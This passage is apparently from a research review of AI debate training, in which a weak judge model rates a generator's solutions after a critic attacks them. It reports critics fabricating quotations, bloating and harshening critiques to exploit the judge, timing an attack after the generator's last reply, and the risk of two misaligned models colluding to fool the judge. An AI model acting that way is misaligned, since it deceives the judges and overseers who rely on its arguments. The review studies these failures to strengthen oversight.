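A critic slowed this down, and letting the generator reply to the critic slowed it further. With both, the generator was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a critique alone. The reply made no difference with the normal judge. Elasky and colleagues also found that rebuttals added little, but they tested models without training them. Further rounds may be worth adding mainly when the judge is weak and the advisors are learning to persuade it.

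The transcripts are less reassuring. When the generator couldn't reply, the critic often made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. When the generator could reply, it resorted to capital letters and accusations. The judge paid more attention to the mathematics in these longer debates, but the advisors didn't give the careful explanations that debate is supposed to encourage.

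### When the critic exploits the judge

The critic earns a reward whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. In preliminary runs, the judge tended to find long critiques convincing, so the critic wrote longer and longer ones until it won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report that the generator's accuracy then collapsed.

They fixed this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalising the critic for exceeding the limit. The critic could still reason privately at any length. These limits kept training stable, but they may stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that with current models and rules, debate training will lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some way.

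The method can work even if the critic is dishonest, because developers would use only the generator's first answer after training and discard the rest of the debate. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, who makes the strongest possible argument whether or not the client is guilty. If correct solutions withstand the critic's arguments more often than wrong ones, training still rewards the generator for solving the problem correctly. Debate training is therefore less demanding than a protocol in which people rely on what both advisors say, but its success is no evidence that the critic can be trusted.

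The critic might argue badly because it can't tell which solutions are wrong, or because it can't convince the judge. To find out which, Kenton and colleagues trained only the critic, using the answer key. It learned reasonably well to classify solutions as right or wrong. When they instead rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The critic could evidently recognise more errors than it could get the judge to act on, perhaps because the judge was too hard to sway or its verdicts were too inconsistent for the critic to learn from.

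#### Better answers despite a worse judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their experiment with a similar one by Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in which the generator's answers improved but the critic increasingly exploited the judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. When the critic had two turns, it learned to say in the first that the solution looked correct and attack it in the second, after the generator's last chance to reply.

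The generator could still improve because a correct solution remained its best chance of a reward, as it was with the hypothetical judge who is right only 42 percent of the time. An experimenter would have concluded from judging accuracy alone that the training was failing, and would have missed the exploitation by looking only at the generator's answers.

The tasks and models may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller open model, on an easier set of mathematics problems that it had already largely mastered. They limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments), which lowered its starting accuracy. Debate showed the clearest benefit in the run where the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. When the judge was as capable as the generator, debate had no clear advantage over training without a critic. These results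 come from a single random seed, so another run might differ.

The Google DeepMind model had more room to improve at both solving problems and criticising solutions. Its critic also had a much tighter word limit. This limit probably accounts for some of the judge's stability, since the critic came to dominate when the same researchers left the limit out. But the models, problems and rules all differed between the studies, so we can't say how much each difference contributed.

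### Selection as a substitute for training

Training runs are expensive, and a poor result may come from the training settings rather than the debate rules. Arcadia Alignment therefore tried to predict the effects of training by selecting from a model's existing answers. For each question in the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 replies to each critique, which took about 52,500 calls and cost around $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then read the arguments and judged how likely each solution was to be right.

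*Best-of-n* selection means drawing n solutions at random and keeping the one the judge likes best. If there are N solutions and r is a solution's rank, with the judge's least favourite ranked 1, the chance of selecting it is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions, the one the judge rates highest has a 2 percent chance of being selected when n is 1 and about an 18 percent chance when n is 10. A larger n simulates stronger training. The researchers could strengthen the critic separately by selecting the critiques that most lowered the judge's opinion of a solution.

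The experiments covered 28 questions across programming, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and mathematical proofs in Lean. Selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest made the generator less accurate on the programming questions but raised its accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 points. Adding a critic counteracted the judge's mistakes on the programming and Lean questions. Adding a reply helped with programming and puzzles but lowered accuracy on the proofs.

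Strengthening the critic made no detectable difference overall. A model that was only told to find faults did about as well as one whose most damaging critiques the researchers had selected. If that held in real training, developers could use a fixed critic and avoid the difficulty of training two opponents at once.

Kenton and colleagues, however, found in preliminary experiments that training with a fixed critic worked no better than training without one. A possible explanation is that selection can only choose from solutions the model already produces for each question, and a trick like impersonating the judge might never appear among 50 ordinary solutions. In training, the generator can learn a trick that gets past the unchanging critic on one problem and then use it on thousands of others.

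Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limitation. Its debaters also had no private reasoning, so critics often raised several false objections before finding a real error, which made the judge suspicious of the real one. With so few questions, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit from a stronger critic. The experiment is useful evidence that a first critique helps, as Elasky and colleagues also found, but weak evidence that the critic doesn't need to keep learning.

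### Judging accuracy in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for debate in 2025. Elasky and colleagues summarise it as an argument that debate training can help produce honest systems. It depends on debate providing a reward that developers can trust, and on further assumptions about convergence, exploration and obfuscated arguments.

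Judging accuracy matters mainly for the first requirement, the trustworthy reward. Elasky and colleagues say their experiments test a narrower prerequisite, whether debate helps a weak judge label answers correctly on tasks that a program can check. A positive result would support the safety case, but the other assumptions could still fail.

*Convergence* means that training settles into a stable pattern of play. Kenton and colleagues tested for this by having each version of the generator and critic play opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. The generator seemed to stop improving after about 40 percent of the training and the critic after about 25 percent, and the two did not cycle through the same tactics. These results are encouraging, but accuracy settled below the ceiling and the critic was still using emphatic language to sway the judge, so training can converge without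 making both advisors honest.

Exploration matters because rewards can only strengthen behaviour that a model tries. In another test, Kenton and colleagues instructed the generator to give wrong answers. It sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." It soon learned during training to ignore the instruction, and it reached about the same peak accuracy as before. The researchers call this a relatively mild test. A model with a learned tendency to mislead might be harder to correct, especially if it rarely tried answering honestly.

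Obfuscated arguments could earn rewards for wrong answers even if training converged and the model explored widely. The mathematics experiment is limited evidence on this point, because its judge only had to decide whether the final answer to a competition problem was correct. Research conclusions that rest on many uncertain steps would be a much harder test.

The reward also depends on both advisors trying to win. Kenton and colleagues warn that two misaligned systems could cooperate to fool the judge. They propose starting debate training before the models are misaligned enough to do this, and rewarding each for defeating the other. Developers could later run full debates on a deployed system's work to catch bad behaviour. The NYU Alignment Research Group notes that researchers who want to use debate this way may expect much higher judging accuracy, even against deliberately deceptive advisors.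 A wrongly accepted answer in deployment could be the harmful action that the debate was supposed to prevent, whereas in training it is one bad reward among many.
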